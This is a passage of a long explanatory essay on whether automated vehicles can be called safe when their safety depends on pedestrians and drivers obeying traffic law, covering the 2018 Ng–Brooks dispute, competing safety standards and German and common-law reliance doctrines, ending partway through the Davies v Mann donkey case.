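# Whether autonomous vehicles can be safe when safety depends on other road users behaving lawfully and considerately

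## The 2018 dispute and the terms it turns on

An automated vehicle is a car, van or lorry that can drive itself. The most capable have an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions without needing a human driver. These vehicles share ordinary streets with people who jaywalk, speed, run red lights and step out from behind parked vans. Engineers, companies and their critics disagree about whether a vehicle can count as safe if its safety depends on those people obeying the rules and making allowances for it. A claim that a vehicle is safe provided that some stated condition holds is a conditional safety claim.

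By late 2026 the question applies to cars that carry passengers every day. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. It operated in 14 cities at the start of that month, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. The Chinese search company Baidu has run its Apollo Go robotaxis commercially in Dubai since March, according to Xia (2026), *Letter from Mideast*, which describes a ride with no driver and no steering wheel. Rides with an empty driver's seat are also commonplace in a Beijing demonstration zone, according to Global Times (2026), *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem*.

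### Ng, Brooks and Marcus

The best-known version of this disagreement dates from the summer of 2018, a few months after an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who had led AI work at Baidu, was chairman of Drive.ai, a Californian start-up about to open a small self-driving van service in Frisco, Texas. Russell Brandom, a reporter for The Verge, asked him whether the self-driving systems of the time could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick if they had never encountered one.

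Ng replied that "many AV [autonomous vehicle] teams could handle a pogo stick user in pedestrian crosswalk", but that bouncing on one "in the middle of a highway would be really dangerous". He said the industry should "partner with the government to ask people to be lawful and considerate" rather than build AI to solve that problem, and added that safety "isn't just about the quality of the AI technology". The roboticist Rodney Brooks reprinted the passage in full and attacked it in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*.

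On 5 July, a writer at the blog Eschaton (2018) noticed that the setting had changed from a crosswalk to a highway, where the bouncing would be illegal. Brandom had asked whether software can cope with a person who moves like nothing it has encountered before. That question still applies at a crosswalk, but moving the person to a highway replaces it with the question of whether they should be there at all. It also brings in physics, since a human driver at highway speed would struggle to avoid somebody bouncing in the lane. Ng's answer did not address the ordinary hard case, a person crossing a city street halfway along the block.

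Brooks claimed not to believe that Ng had said any of this and attributed the words to an invented "Professor Confused". But Ng had already made the point in *Self-driving cars are here*, his open letter announcing the Frisco service. He wrote that a self-driving car's safety depends partly on "the behavior of the people around it", and asked residents to be lawful on the roads and "considerate of self-driving cars". The letter is milder than the interview, though. In it Ng called safety "every self-driving company's responsibility" and listed Drive.ai's planned measures: painting the vans bright orange, fitting outside panels to show messages to pedestrians, keeping to a limited area, and starting with safety drivers aboard. The sentence Brooks attacked first, that the problem is less about building a perfect system than about training bystanders, is Brandom's paraphrase, not a quotation.

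Brooks replied with a reductio. Self-driving cars were supposed to end traffic deaths, but now they would do so only if everyone first learned to behave differently. If people will change when asked, he wrote, "let's change everyone's behavior today, right now", and save the 35,000 people who die each year on American roads and the million who die worldwide, without any robots. He sarcastically proposed that the government make drunk driving illegal, which it had long been, and then ask everyone to obey.

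Brooks's argument presents Ng with a dilemma. If people comply when asked, much of the safety case for automation disappears, and if they don't, a vehicle that depends on their compliance is not safe. But the argument proves less than Brooks wanted, because requests can work to a limited degree and in a limited area. Ng was asking people around one Texas office park, not a whole country, to take care near bright orange vans. Partial compliance would reduce the risk without removing it, so somebody still has to explain how the vans deal with people who don't comply.

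In August, Ng repeated himself to Jeremy Kahn of Bloomberg, in a story the Los Angeles Times also ran: "Please be lawful and please be considerate." Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who studies human and artificial intelligence, told Kahn that Ng was "just redefining the goal posts to make the job easier". Marcus said that if self-driving vehicles are safe only when completely segregated from human drivers and pedestrians, we already have that technology in trains. Brooks had been making a similar comparison for some time. In an earlier essay, he counted fifteen fully driverless train systems in the United States, mostly in airports and all on tracks that no pedestrian or other vehicle crosses.

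Ng's defence was that people have always adjusted to new kinds of transport. When railways came, they learned not to stand on the track. Drivers learned that school buses stop often and that small children may dart across the road, so they drive more cautiously near the buses. D Magazine reported that he had also likened the Frisco vans to ambulances. The school-bus example is an odd choice for his argument, because the drivers adjust their behaviour rather than the children on foot.

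Two of the largest developers, Uber and Waymo, did not take Ng's side. Both told Kahn by email that they aimed to build cars that can handle the world as it is, without depending on any change in human behaviour. Such aims are easy to state, and after the fatal crash in Tempe, presumably neither company wanted to look as if it were blaming pedestrians. But outsiders can still hold both companies to these aims, which set a stricter standard than Ng's.

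Engineers had already been having a version of this argument. According to Highways Magazine, Ng and his colleague Yuanqing Lin argued in Wired, while still at Baidu, that automated vehicles needed "modest changes" to the roads. They noted, for example, that the cars could not reliably understand a construction worker's hand gestures. Brad Templeton, a software developer who had worked on such vehicles at Google, answered in *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* with what he calls the first law of robocars, which is to improve the car to match the world rather than ask the world to change. He reasoned that a company that needs roads or habits to change must wait for other people to change them, and until then can drive only where they have. Yet Templeton had some sympathy for Ng in 2018. In *The dance between pedestrians and robocars* he expected pedestrians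 to adapt somewhat, as they have to human drivers, but held that the cars have "an absolute duty" not to put pedestrians at more risk than human drivers do.

### What the system does, and where other people come in

An automated driving system (ADS) repeats four steps many times a second: perception, prediction, planning and action. In perception, software turns data from cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, into a set of objects with positions and speeds. In prediction, it estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. In planning, it picks a path and a speed that keep clear of the likely paths of others and still get the vehicle to its destination. In action, it sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. Some developers combine several of these steps in one large neural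 network, but the network still has to perform the same tasks.

Predicting what a person on the kerb will do is much harder than predicting what a parked van will do. Templeton thinks a car should detect nearby pedestrians so reliably that people can take it for granted; the harder task is working out what a pedestrian plans to do. Somebody standing at a corner may be about to cross, or may be on the phone or waiting for a friend. Maya Pindeus, whose London start-up built models of pedestrian behaviour, told Kahn that most vision systems in use simply drew a box around an object and labelled it "person", without analysing what the person was doing. She had a product to sell and was describing the systems of 2018, but she was right to focus on interpreting pedestrians' behaviour.

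Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. Take a car at 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres a second, that can brake at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

13.4² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 12.8 metres

Ng's letter put a self-driving car's reaction time at under a tenth of a second, which adds at most 1.3 metres to its stopping distance. So however quickly the software reacts, the car will hit a person who steps into the lane less than about 14 metres ahead and stays there, unless it has room to swerve or had already slowed down. At 15 miles an hour, that distance falls to about 4 metres.

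A designer can therefore have the car slow down whenever anybody might step out. Templeton points out that not even pedestrians want every robocar to slow to 15 mph on a 30 mph street each time somebody on the sidewalk might cross. Better prediction lets the car slow only for people who are likely to step out. Where prediction falls short and the car keeps its speed, safety depends on people staying where they are, and Ng's request was meant to cover those cases.

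The dispute concerns Level 4 vehicles, as defined on the 0 to 5 scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system does all the driving and never needs a human to take over, but it works only within set conditions, such as particular streets, speeds and weather. Level 5 would have no such limits. Drive.ai planned to reach driverless operation in stages, first with a safety driver, then with a "chaperone" in the passenger seat, and finally with only passengers in the van and remote staff to advise it.

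Every Level 4 service thus already operates under conditions, but the company controls them. It can keep its cars in the depot during a snowstorm or leave an awkward junction off the map. It cannot know in advance whether a man beside a parked van will step into the road, so a safety claim that assumes he won't depends on a condition the company cannot control.

The operator is the company that runs the vehicles on the road. It need not be the company that built the technology or the one that sells the ride. *Uber launches Baidu’s fully driverless Apollo Go in Dubai* (Leggett, 2026), for example, reports that riders in Dubai can book Baidu's cars through Uber. The passenger rides inside and takes no part in the driving. A third party is anyone else in a crash, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or another driver. Ng addressed the request to third parties, who have not agreed to anything, whereas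 passengers have at least chosen to get in.

### Lawful without considerate, considerate without lawful

Ng asked for people to be both lawful and considerate, but a road user can easily be lawful without being considerate. A driver can keep to the speed limit, signal every turn and hold a steady gap to the car in front, yet never let anybody merge. The pedestrians who "prank" Waymo's cars by stepping in front of them, moving away and stepping back again may also be lawful but inconsiderate. If they do it on a crosswalk with the signal in their favour, it is hard to name a traffic rule they break.

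The reverse case is the jaywalker who waits for a gap, crosses briskly and makes no one brake. Brooks described a subtler version from his own neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts. People there who want to cross between junctions step partly into the road, expecting the second approaching car to stop rather than the first, and local drivers know the custom. Templeton adds that much of what people call jaywalking is legal even in the United States, because many states give cars the right of way outside crosswalks without making it illegal to cross there.

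The difference between lawfulness and consideration matters when building or judging a safety claim. A designer can look up traffic law, and an investigator can determine afterwards whether someone broke it. Standards of consideration are unwritten and vary from street to street. In busy Central Square, a few blocks from Brooks's home, pedestrians mostly keep to the marked crossings, and some give up their right of way to wave through a driver who has waited patiently. A car that cannot recognize the wave or respond to it stays stuck. A car can also be too courteous. Google's engineers found that their car could not get away from a four-way stop because it kept yielding, so they had to program it to assert its turn.

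Prediction software depends most on people behaving as it predicts, which is different from behaving lawfully or considerately. The Cambridge jaywalker may break a rule but is fairly predictable to anyone who knows the street, while the pogo-stick rider in the crosswalk is hard to predict despite breaking no rule. "Be lawful and considerate" may be sound advice, but people could follow it fully and still act in ways the software didn't predict.

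### Four questions in one

Much of the heated disagreement in 2018 arose because people were answering different questions, some about safety and others about fault. Streetsblog's *If Self-Driving Cars Can’t Detect Jaywalkers, They Shouldn’t Be on the Roads* (2018) has a title about what the cars can do, but its opening line is about who is to blame when one hits a pedestrian. Brooks ended by warning pedestrians that the cars would be "licensed to kill you", and that it would be their own fault. Ng was talking about safety, but half of his remedy, that people should be lawful, is the kind of thing people say when deciding who is at fault.

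Suppose a woman steps out between two parked vans, away from any crossing, and an automated taxi brakes but still hits her and breaks her leg. This crash alone can't show whether the taxi is safe, because safety concerns the risk it poses over all its trips, including trips among people who do what she did. Fault concerns conduct in this particular crash, and may well be mostly hers. Who must compensate her depends on local law. Under comparative fault, a court divides the damages according to each party's share of the blame, while under strict liability the operator may owe her compensation without any proof that it did wrong. Accountability means explaining what happened, accepting sanctions and correcting the cause. The operator may have to do all of that even if it owes her nothing, since it holds the sensor records and only the companies behind the taxi can change how the next one behaves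 in the same situation.

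## What "safe" means when a safety claim depends on other people

Every moving vehicle poses some risk, so somebody has to decide how much it can pose and still be called safe. Engineers, regulators and companies use three different standards, and the same vehicle can pass two and fail the third.

### Three standards of safety

Safety engineers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase from ISO 26262, an international standard on malfunctions in road vehicles. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, examine this definition in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They explain that risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". This leaves open how much risk is acceptable.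 Their paper *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) lists factors that determine this in the United States, including how useful the product is, how likely and how severe the harm is, and whether a safer design is available and feasible.

Positive risk balance instead requires the vehicle to do less harm overall than human drivers would. A German government ethics commission adopted this standard in 2017, holding that automated vehicles should be licensed only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The result depends on which human drivers the assessor chooses for the comparison. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations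 of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 uses "careful and competent human drivers". The British test is harder to pass because it excludes drunk and distracted drivers.

The remaining standard is that the vehicle does no harm through its own fault. Companies imply this standard more often than they state it. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, complains that companies argue a crash should not count against them if somebody else was to blame. Andrew Ng's request that people be lawful suits this standard well, because a person who ignores the request and gets hurt is likely to be at least partly at fault.

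Regulators combine the standards. In June 2026 the UN vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The January draft, quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also said that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". This is close to the own-fault standard, but people dispute whether a car "causes" a collision with somebody who runs in front of it.

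A fleet of automated taxis can be safe by one standard and unsafe by another. In an invented example, human drivers covering a certain mileage in one city would have had crashes that seriously injured 100 people, 60 in vehicles and 40 on foot. Automated taxis doing the same work have crashes that seriously injure 80, 30 in vehicles and 50 on foot. All 50 pedestrians stepped out where they had no right of way, and other drivers who were speeding or running red lights caused the other 30 injuries. A software change that slowed the taxis beside rows of parked vans would have prevented 30 of the pedestrian injuries and added a few seconds to a typical trip.

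This fleet has a positive risk balance and is never at fault. But because such a cheap remedy is available, the risk to pedestrians looks unreasonable on the American factors. It might not be unreasonable in the EU, because the 2022 regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than a manually driven vehicle's, and this fleet's is lower. That definition in effect makes the unreasonable-risk standard the same as positive risk balance.

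Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit ordinary cars. The robotaxis are never to blame, but they do worse than human drivers on this kind of crash. In his later essay, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The roads would be more dangerous than they are now, but American regulators usually order recalls for specific defects and might not find any.

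### The argument, and the conditions a company can keep

The case against resting safety on other people's good behaviour has three premises:

1. A safety claim must hold in the traffic where the vehicle will run.
2. In that traffic, some people break the rules at rates known in advance, and nobody can rely on some others, such as small children, to comply.
3. A vehicle whose designers assumed that everyone complies will injure some people it could have spared.

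Therefore the vehicle's safety cannot rest on their compliance.

The obvious objection to the premise about real traffic is that every safety claim has conditions. A car, for example, is safe only if its brakes work. If a company can assume that the brakes work, it is not clear why it cannot also assume that pedestrians obey the law.

In fact engineers do not simply assume sound brakes. They estimate how often brakes fail and what happens when they do, and they include the result in the total. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes such a calculation for automated vehicles. For each kind of situation that the vehicle may meet, an assessor multiplies three quantities and then adds up the products:

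risk = sum over all scenarios of (exposure × probability of a crash × severity)

Exposure is how often the vehicle meets a given situation. Assuming that pedestrians comply with the law means setting exposure to zero for every scenario in which one steps into the road unlawfully.

Suppose, for illustration, that a taxi's brakes fail on one trip in ten million, and that a crash always follows. Suppose also that someone steps out in front of the taxi on one trip in a thousand, and that it avoids hitting 99 out of 100 of these people. People stepping out then lead to one crash in 100,000 trips, a hundred times as many as brake failure. An assessor who assumed that pedestrians obey the law would miss almost all of the crashes.

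It also matters who controls the condition. An operator can reasonably depend on its brakes because it can inspect and repair them, but it has no such control over a stranger on the pavement. It can also reasonably depend on things it doesn't control if they almost never fail. A taxi company can assume that bridges will hold, for example, because they so rarely collapse. Other people's obedience to traffic law is outside the operator's control and is not that reliable.

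A company might try to avoid this problem by adding the condition to the vehicle's operational design domain, the set of conditions its designers built it for. Under the draft UN regulation, as Sidley describes it, manufacturers must include other road users in their description of the domain, along with roads, speed limits and weather. Limiting the domain to "streets where pedestrians obey the signals" would make the safety claim technically true.

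Koopman and Widen give a good reason to reject this. Traditional safety arguments needed to cover only "a given environment" because a human operator kept the machine inside it, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. A driverless vehicle has to keep itself inside its domain and respond acceptably when something suddenly forces it out. A taxi can detect heavy rain and pull over. But it can't detect that a pedestrian is ignoring the signal until the pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, and by then the taxi is outside its domain with a person in front of it.

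A safety claim can still legitimately include assumptions about how people behave. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can reduce the uncertainty of an open world but never eliminate it, because they cannot foresee every situation. They therefore want developers to document their assumptions and check them in the field. If an assumption turns out to have hidden some of the risk, the company should reassess and update the vehicle, and in severe cases ground the fleet. For example, a robotaxi company could assume that one pedestrian in a thousand steps into the road at a particular place, and check that rate with the taxis' own cameras. If it assumed instead that pedestrians never step out, the cameras would show within days that this was false.

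### What anybody can know about rule-breaking

The premise about rule-breaking has some support in law. The European Commission regulation requires that a vehicle pose no unreasonable risk from hazards that include "reasonably foreseeable misuse/errors" by other road users. Koopman and Widen write that a computer driver should expect violations such as speeding, rolling through stops, using the wrong lane, entering a junction just after the light turns red, and crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

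Behavior can be "known in advance" for crowds but not for individuals. After a month on a street, a company can estimate how many people cross it halfway along the block, but not who will do it next. A rough estimate is enough for the argument, provided the rate is well above zero and would stay there even if people were asked to behave. Campaigns might lower the rate among adults, but they will not do much to change how a three-year-old behaves.

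The premise does go too far where behaviour is rare. Koopman and Widen warn that road hazards may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a very large number of different hazards, each extremely infrequent, together make up a substantial share of the risk. Nobody knows, for example, how often a vehicle will meet a pogo-stick rider on a crosswalk. This makes it hard to calculate a vehicle's risk before launch, but it does not support a company's assumption that other road users will obey the law. Many of these rare behaviours, including the pogo-stick rider's, are lawful, so a vehicle built for a perfectly law-abiding public would still meet them.

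### Crashes that no vehicle can avoid

Developers have built vehicles that rely on other people following the rules, and people have been hurt. Koopman and Widen, drawing on the federal investigation, recount that the software in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 was designed on the assumption that people cross only at official crosswalks. That assumption was one of several causes. The tracking software had other defects, Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking, and the test driver was not watching the road.

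The other example, based on a 2022 robotaxi crash in California, is a purer case. A robotaxi is about to turn left at night across the path of an oncoming car. The oncoming car is speeding, but it is in a turn-only lane, so the software calculates that it will have to slow down to turn, leaving time for the robotaxi to go first. The car goes straight instead. The robotaxi detects that its plan has failed and stops in the other car's lane, and several people are injured in the collision. The company argues that the injuries should not count against its safety record, because the other driver was more at fault. But nobody would have been hurt if the robotaxi had waited a few seconds for the car to pass.

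This reasoning has a limit, because some people step out too late for any vehicle to stop. How many depends on how fast the vehicle was travelling. The car in the earlier example reacts in a tenth of a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If someone steps out 11 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 15 miles an hour if it was travelling at 30, but stops in time if it was travelling at 25. If they step out one metre ahead, the car can stop only if it was travelling at less than about 7 miles an hour. A crash that is unavoidable once the person is in the road may have been easy to avoid five seconds earlier. Koopman therefore wants assessors to ask whether a vehicle had slowed down for a chaotic street before any conflict appeared.

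No town would accept cars that pass every pedestrian at 7 miles an hour. Nolte and colleagues argue that excessive caution sacrifices mobility, so developers can only reduce the risk to a tolerable level. As an example of a law that overlooks this, they cite Germany's 2022 ordinance on autonomous vehicles, which requires the authorities to revoke a permit if dangers to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Read literally, that prohibits every automated vehicle, and every human driver would fail it too. A more realistic clause in the same ordinance allows danger that does not significantly exceed the general risk of local traffic.

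UN Regulation 157, an earlier and narrower set of rules for automated lane-keeping on motorways, limits the duty to avoid collisions to those that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It includes driver models to help set this limit. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes how two of these models identify the preventable cases, which the system must avoid, in three kinds of motorway event. Identifying preventable cases is easier on a motorway than on a city street, where there are pedestrians and a far wider range of possible events.

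So a company may fairly refuse to promise that its vehicle is safe whatever others do, since no moving vehicle can be. It can still promise that the vehicle is safe given how people actually behave, which is all the argument requires. The conclusion needs a similar limit, because a safety claim can rely on most people complying most of the time, but not on everybody complying. Every driver relies on most people complying, or nobody could drive through a green light at normal speed.

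Even so, injuring people whom the vehicle could have spared makes it unsafe only by some standards. Under the own-fault standard, these injuries don't count if the injured people broke the rules. Under positive risk balance, they count in full, but harm prevented elsewhere can outweigh them. The argument is strongest under the unreasonable-risk standard, but it also needs the premise that the company could have spared these people with acceptable trade-offs. That is hard to deny for the left-turning robotaxi, which only had to wait a few seconds. A rule limiting every car to 15 on every street with a pavement would be much harder to defend.

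### Koopman and Widen's case against a single total

Koopman and Widen accept that positive risk balance is necessary for safety but deny that it is sufficient, because a total does not show who gets hurt or how. In one of their hypothetical cases, road deaths fall by half while pedestrian deaths double. Koopman puts American road deaths at about 40,000 a year, and pedestrian deaths at 7,522 in 2022. On those figures, total deaths would fall to 20,000 and pedestrian deaths would rise to about 15,000. Pedestrians would go from 19% of the dead to 75%, and many of them would never have ridden in the vehicles that made everybody else safer. The invented taxi fleet is a milder example, in which total injuries fall from 100 to 80 but pedestrian injuries rise from 40 to 50.

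A good overall record can also hide negligent driving. Suppose an automated car runs a red light and kills somebody on a crosswalk. A human driver who did that could not use an excellent record as a defense, because courts judge the particular act. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and they want the same rule for computer drivers. They are just as firm that avoiding blame is not enough, and they ask companies to beat human drivers both on crashes that were the vehicle's fault and on all crashes.

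Koopman and Widen also point out that the improvement may not come from the automated driving. New robotaxis have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. A fleet could therefore be safer than the average human driver even if its software drove worse than a person would in the same car. They call this a risk subsidy, and cite an estimate by Noah Goodall that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off. That feature needed constant human supervision, so the estimate is weak evidence about Level 4 vehicles, but it shows that the effect is possible.

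Koopman and Widen's remedy is to redefine safety. Under their definitions, a system is acceptable if a structured argument, supported by evidence, shows that it meets all its safety constraints. A constraint is any limit that the requirements of affected people place on the system. Absence of unreasonable risk and positive risk balance become two constraints alongside others, such as limits on the risk to particular groups. Losses include harm without a collision, as when a stranded robotaxi blocks a fire engine. The definition of loss includes a note that "[a]llocation of blame does not affect whether a loss occurred," so a jaywalker's broken leg counts as a loss even if the jaywalker was at fault.

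An automated fleet passes a net test if it causes no more total harm than human drivers. It passes a test by groups if the same is true separately for pedestrians, cyclists, passengers and so on. Any fleet that passes the group test also passes the net test, but the taxi fleet shows that the reverse does not hold. Koopman later called the group approach "satisficing", a term from the economist Herbert Simon. Under this approach, a company must reach an acceptable threshold on every constraint, and a surplus on one cannot make up for a shortfall on another. His examples include defensive driving as good as a competent commercial driver's and no substantive increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users.

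Some of this is less new than it looks. Nolte and colleagues object that existing definitions of risk already cover more than physical harm, and that the new definition of loss mostly moves the complexity elsewhere. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes that developers set limits for individual scenarios as well as for the vehicle as a whole. The taxi fleet would fail a limit on the risk to people stepping out between parked vans, without any new definition of safety.

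A more serious difficulty is that failing any one constraint fails the whole fleet, and someone has to decide which groups get a constraint. The more groups there are, the more likely an acceptable fleet is to fail by chance. Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, and each group's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Koopman's word "substantive" helps, but regulators would still need to say how large an increase must be to count, and how sure of it they must be.

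### The case for putting total harm first

The opposing view starts from the number of people who die on the roads now. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" in the New York Times. More than 39,000 Americans had died in crashes the year before. The surgeon argued that doctors end a trial early if the treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. Koopman and Widen attribute a similar position to Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, who argued in 2017 for deploying the technology once it is 10% better than human drivers.

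In response, Schneier cites a forthcoming book. One of its authors says regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. This reply is weak because people die in many drug trials, and the doctors monitoring a trial care about whether more people die with the drug than without it.

Koopman describes a thought experiment in which every American car becomes automated overnight and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 are children in marked school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding robotaxis that ran a red light. He asks whether the headline would be "30,000 lives saved!" or one about the children, and guesses the latter.

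Koopman is surely right about the headlines, but they are evidence of what the public would accept, not of what is safe or right. Rejecting this fleet outright and keeping human drivers means choosing 30,000 more deaths a year. Those people, some of them children themselves, matter as much as the children in his case. They attract less sympathy because nobody can identify which people the robotaxis would have saved. This is the best argument for putting total harm first, and Koopman concedes part of it in a footnote, where he calls his case extreme and agrees that saving lives overall is good.

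The complaint about fairness remains. If a change makes riding much safer but walking riskier, an adult who does both may be safer overall, while a child who only walks is at greater risk and never agreed to the change.

A company rarely has to choose between a defective fleet and none, though. It can fix the software, and anyone who cares about total harm should insist that it does, because a fleet that kills nobody is better than one that kills 10,000. Minimizing total harm means comparing a vehicle with the best version its makers could put on the road, as well as with human drivers. In the invented taxi example, slowing down beside parked vans would cut injuries from 80 to 50. Someone who counts only total harm therefore has the same reason as Koopman and Widen to demand the change, even though the pedestrians were jaywalking. They might disagree about whether the taxis should keep running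 in the meantime. That disagreement hardly matters if the new software takes a week, but more people would die if the taxis stayed off the road for three years.

The two sides mainly disagree about cases where obeying a constraint does more harm than breaking it. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that rolls through stop signs when the junction looks clear, and a study showing that this prevents enough rear-end collisions to improve safety overall. They would still forbid it, and in their other 2024 paper they tell companies that find traffic laws too strict to lobby for new ones. Until the law changed, some people would be hurt in rear-end collisions that rolling through could have prevented. But a pedestrian who sees a car approaching a stop sign expects it to stop, and an operator that lets its cars ignore rules it finds unhelpful has a weak case for asking everyone else to obey the law.

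## What drivers may expect of others and owe to those who break the rules

Courts were deciding how far road users may rely on one another long before anyone automated a car. In *Toronto Railway v King*, a 1908 case that the legal research company Alexi quotes, Lord Atkinson said that traffic "would be impossible" if drivers did not more or less assume that everyone else would observe the rules. But courts have never let drivers assume this in all circumstances, and many later cases are about when a driver must stop assuming it.

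### The German principle of trust

German traffic law has a principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*). The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH) gives the modern version in *VI ZR 11/21* (2023): a road user who obeys the rules may expect others not to endanger traffic by breaking them, unless something in the visible situation gives reason to think otherwise. Kirschbaum's history of the principle dates its rise to the early 1930s, when German law moved away from an "axiom of mistrust".

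In that case, a man ran across a bridge in Berlin at about 11 p.m., and a car coming from his right hit him in the far lane. The lower court held that the driver did not have to react until the man crossed the centre line, because drivers can assume a pedestrian will stop there and let them pass. The BGH ruled that this applied the principle too broadly. Drivers must watch the whole width of the road. This man was running and had given no sign of noticing the car. If the driver had a clear view, which the lower court had left open, he should have anticipated that the man might keep going.

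The road was about 12.5 metres wide, and an expert put the man's speed at 12 to 18 kilometres an hour, so he needed between 1.3 and 1.9 seconds to reach the centre line. At 50 kilometres an hour, the usual limit in German towns, a car covers 17 to 26 metres in that time. Once the driver has reacted, a car braking hard from that speed needs about 14 metres to stop.

The court kept the presumption for people whose behaviour is less alarming. A driver need not expect an adult at the kerb to step out just in front of the car, or a pedestrian who has stopped in the middle of the road to start walking again without warning.

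Some violations are so common that drivers must prepare for them before they see any sign of them. In the BGH's *VI ZR 77/23* (2023), a care worker drove past a refuse lorry at 13 kilometres an hour, leaving a gap of about 50 centimetres, and hit a large bin that a refuse collector was pushing across the road behind the lorry. The collector was at fault for not looking, but the court held that the care worker was too, because collectors in a hurry typically step out from behind the lorry without checking. With so little room, she should have driven slowly enough to stop at once. The court added that drivers need not expect all conceivable misconduct, and that people who break the rules themselves generally cannot invoke the principle of trust.

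How much a driver must slow down depends on how quickly they react. At 13 kilometres an hour, a person who takes a second to react and then brakes hard stops in about 4.5 metres. An ADS that reacts in a tenth of a second stops in about 1.3 metres. If the ADS slows down for lorries, it could therefore pass the lorry somewhat faster than a person and still meet the same duty.

The principle also does not apply to people who cannot be expected to look after themselves. Section 3(2a) of the German road traffic regulations (StVO) contains a special rule for children, older people and people who need help. Austrian law has a similar exception, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 3 StVO 1960*. Drivers there may not rely on children, people with impaired sight who carry a white stick or wear a yellow armband, people with an obvious physical impairment, or anyone whose conspicuous behaviour shows that they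 cannot understand the dangers of traffic or act accordingly. Drivers must slow down and be ready to brake, so that they do not endanger these people at all. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1968), put a nine-year-old in this group and told drivers to bear in mind that children at play easily forget to be careful.

An ADS can apply such a rule only if its software distinguishes these people from everyone else. A system that draws a box around a nine-year-old and labels it "person", as Maya Pindeus said most did in 2018, cannot detect that the presumption no longer applies.

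### Reliance and notice in the common law

California's courts give juries a similar rule. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 411. Reliance on Good Conduct of Others* (2025), people may expect others to take reasonable care and obey the law unless they know, or should know, that the others will not. Because the rule includes "should know," a driver gains nothing by not looking. The California Court of Appeal's *Koenig v. Coe* quotes an earlier ruling that reliance ends once a driver has had "an opportunity, by the use of reasonable care, to know" that someone is breaking the law.

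Pedestrians have the same right. In the California Supreme Court's *Novak v. Dewar* (1961), Nora Novak was in a crosswalk, crossing on a green light, when a driver turned left and hit her. She had watched his car approach, and he argued that she was partly to blame. The court disagreed, holding that she could assume he would give way until she saw him turning into her path. So the people Ng asked to be considerate of automated vehicles already had a legal right to expect those vehicles to obey the law around them.

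English judges tend to ask what a reasonably careful driver would have done. Worthington and Madan (2022), in *Liability in road traffic accidents involving pedestrians*, explain that such a driver takes precautions against a real risk but need not take extraordinary precautions against a mere possibility. In one case they discuss, *Chan v Peters*, a 17-year-old jogged out from behind a parked car near a school and was visible for only 0.6 seconds before the collision. The driver was travelling at about 25 mph in a 30 mph zone, it was not the end of the school day, and nobody was getting on or off a nearby bus. The judge found that she had not been negligent.

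Courts can be stricter with drivers at a pedestrian crossing. Commercial Motor's *When Pedestrians Must Pay* reports that in 1947 Lord Greene, one of England's most senior judges, said a driver "is entitled to assume" that pedestrians will obey the lights, subject to an ordinary duty of care. But two years later the House of Lords ruled against a bus driver in a case where a woman had crossed against the lights, hidden from him by a vehicle standing at the crossing. Pedestrian Law Scotland's *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson [1949]* recounts that the Lords held he had breached the crossing regulations because, unable to see whether anyone was there, he should have been going slowly enough to stop. The driver in *Chan* also had a blocked view, but was not approaching a place where people were supposed to cross.

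### The donkey on the highway

Once a driver has reason to stop relying on other road users, their being in the wrong does not excuse hitting them. In the classic case, *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man tied the forefeet of his donkey together and left it to graze on a public road about eight yards wide. A waggon drawn by three horses came downhill at what a witness called "a smartish pace", with its driver some way behind the horses, and ran the donkey over.

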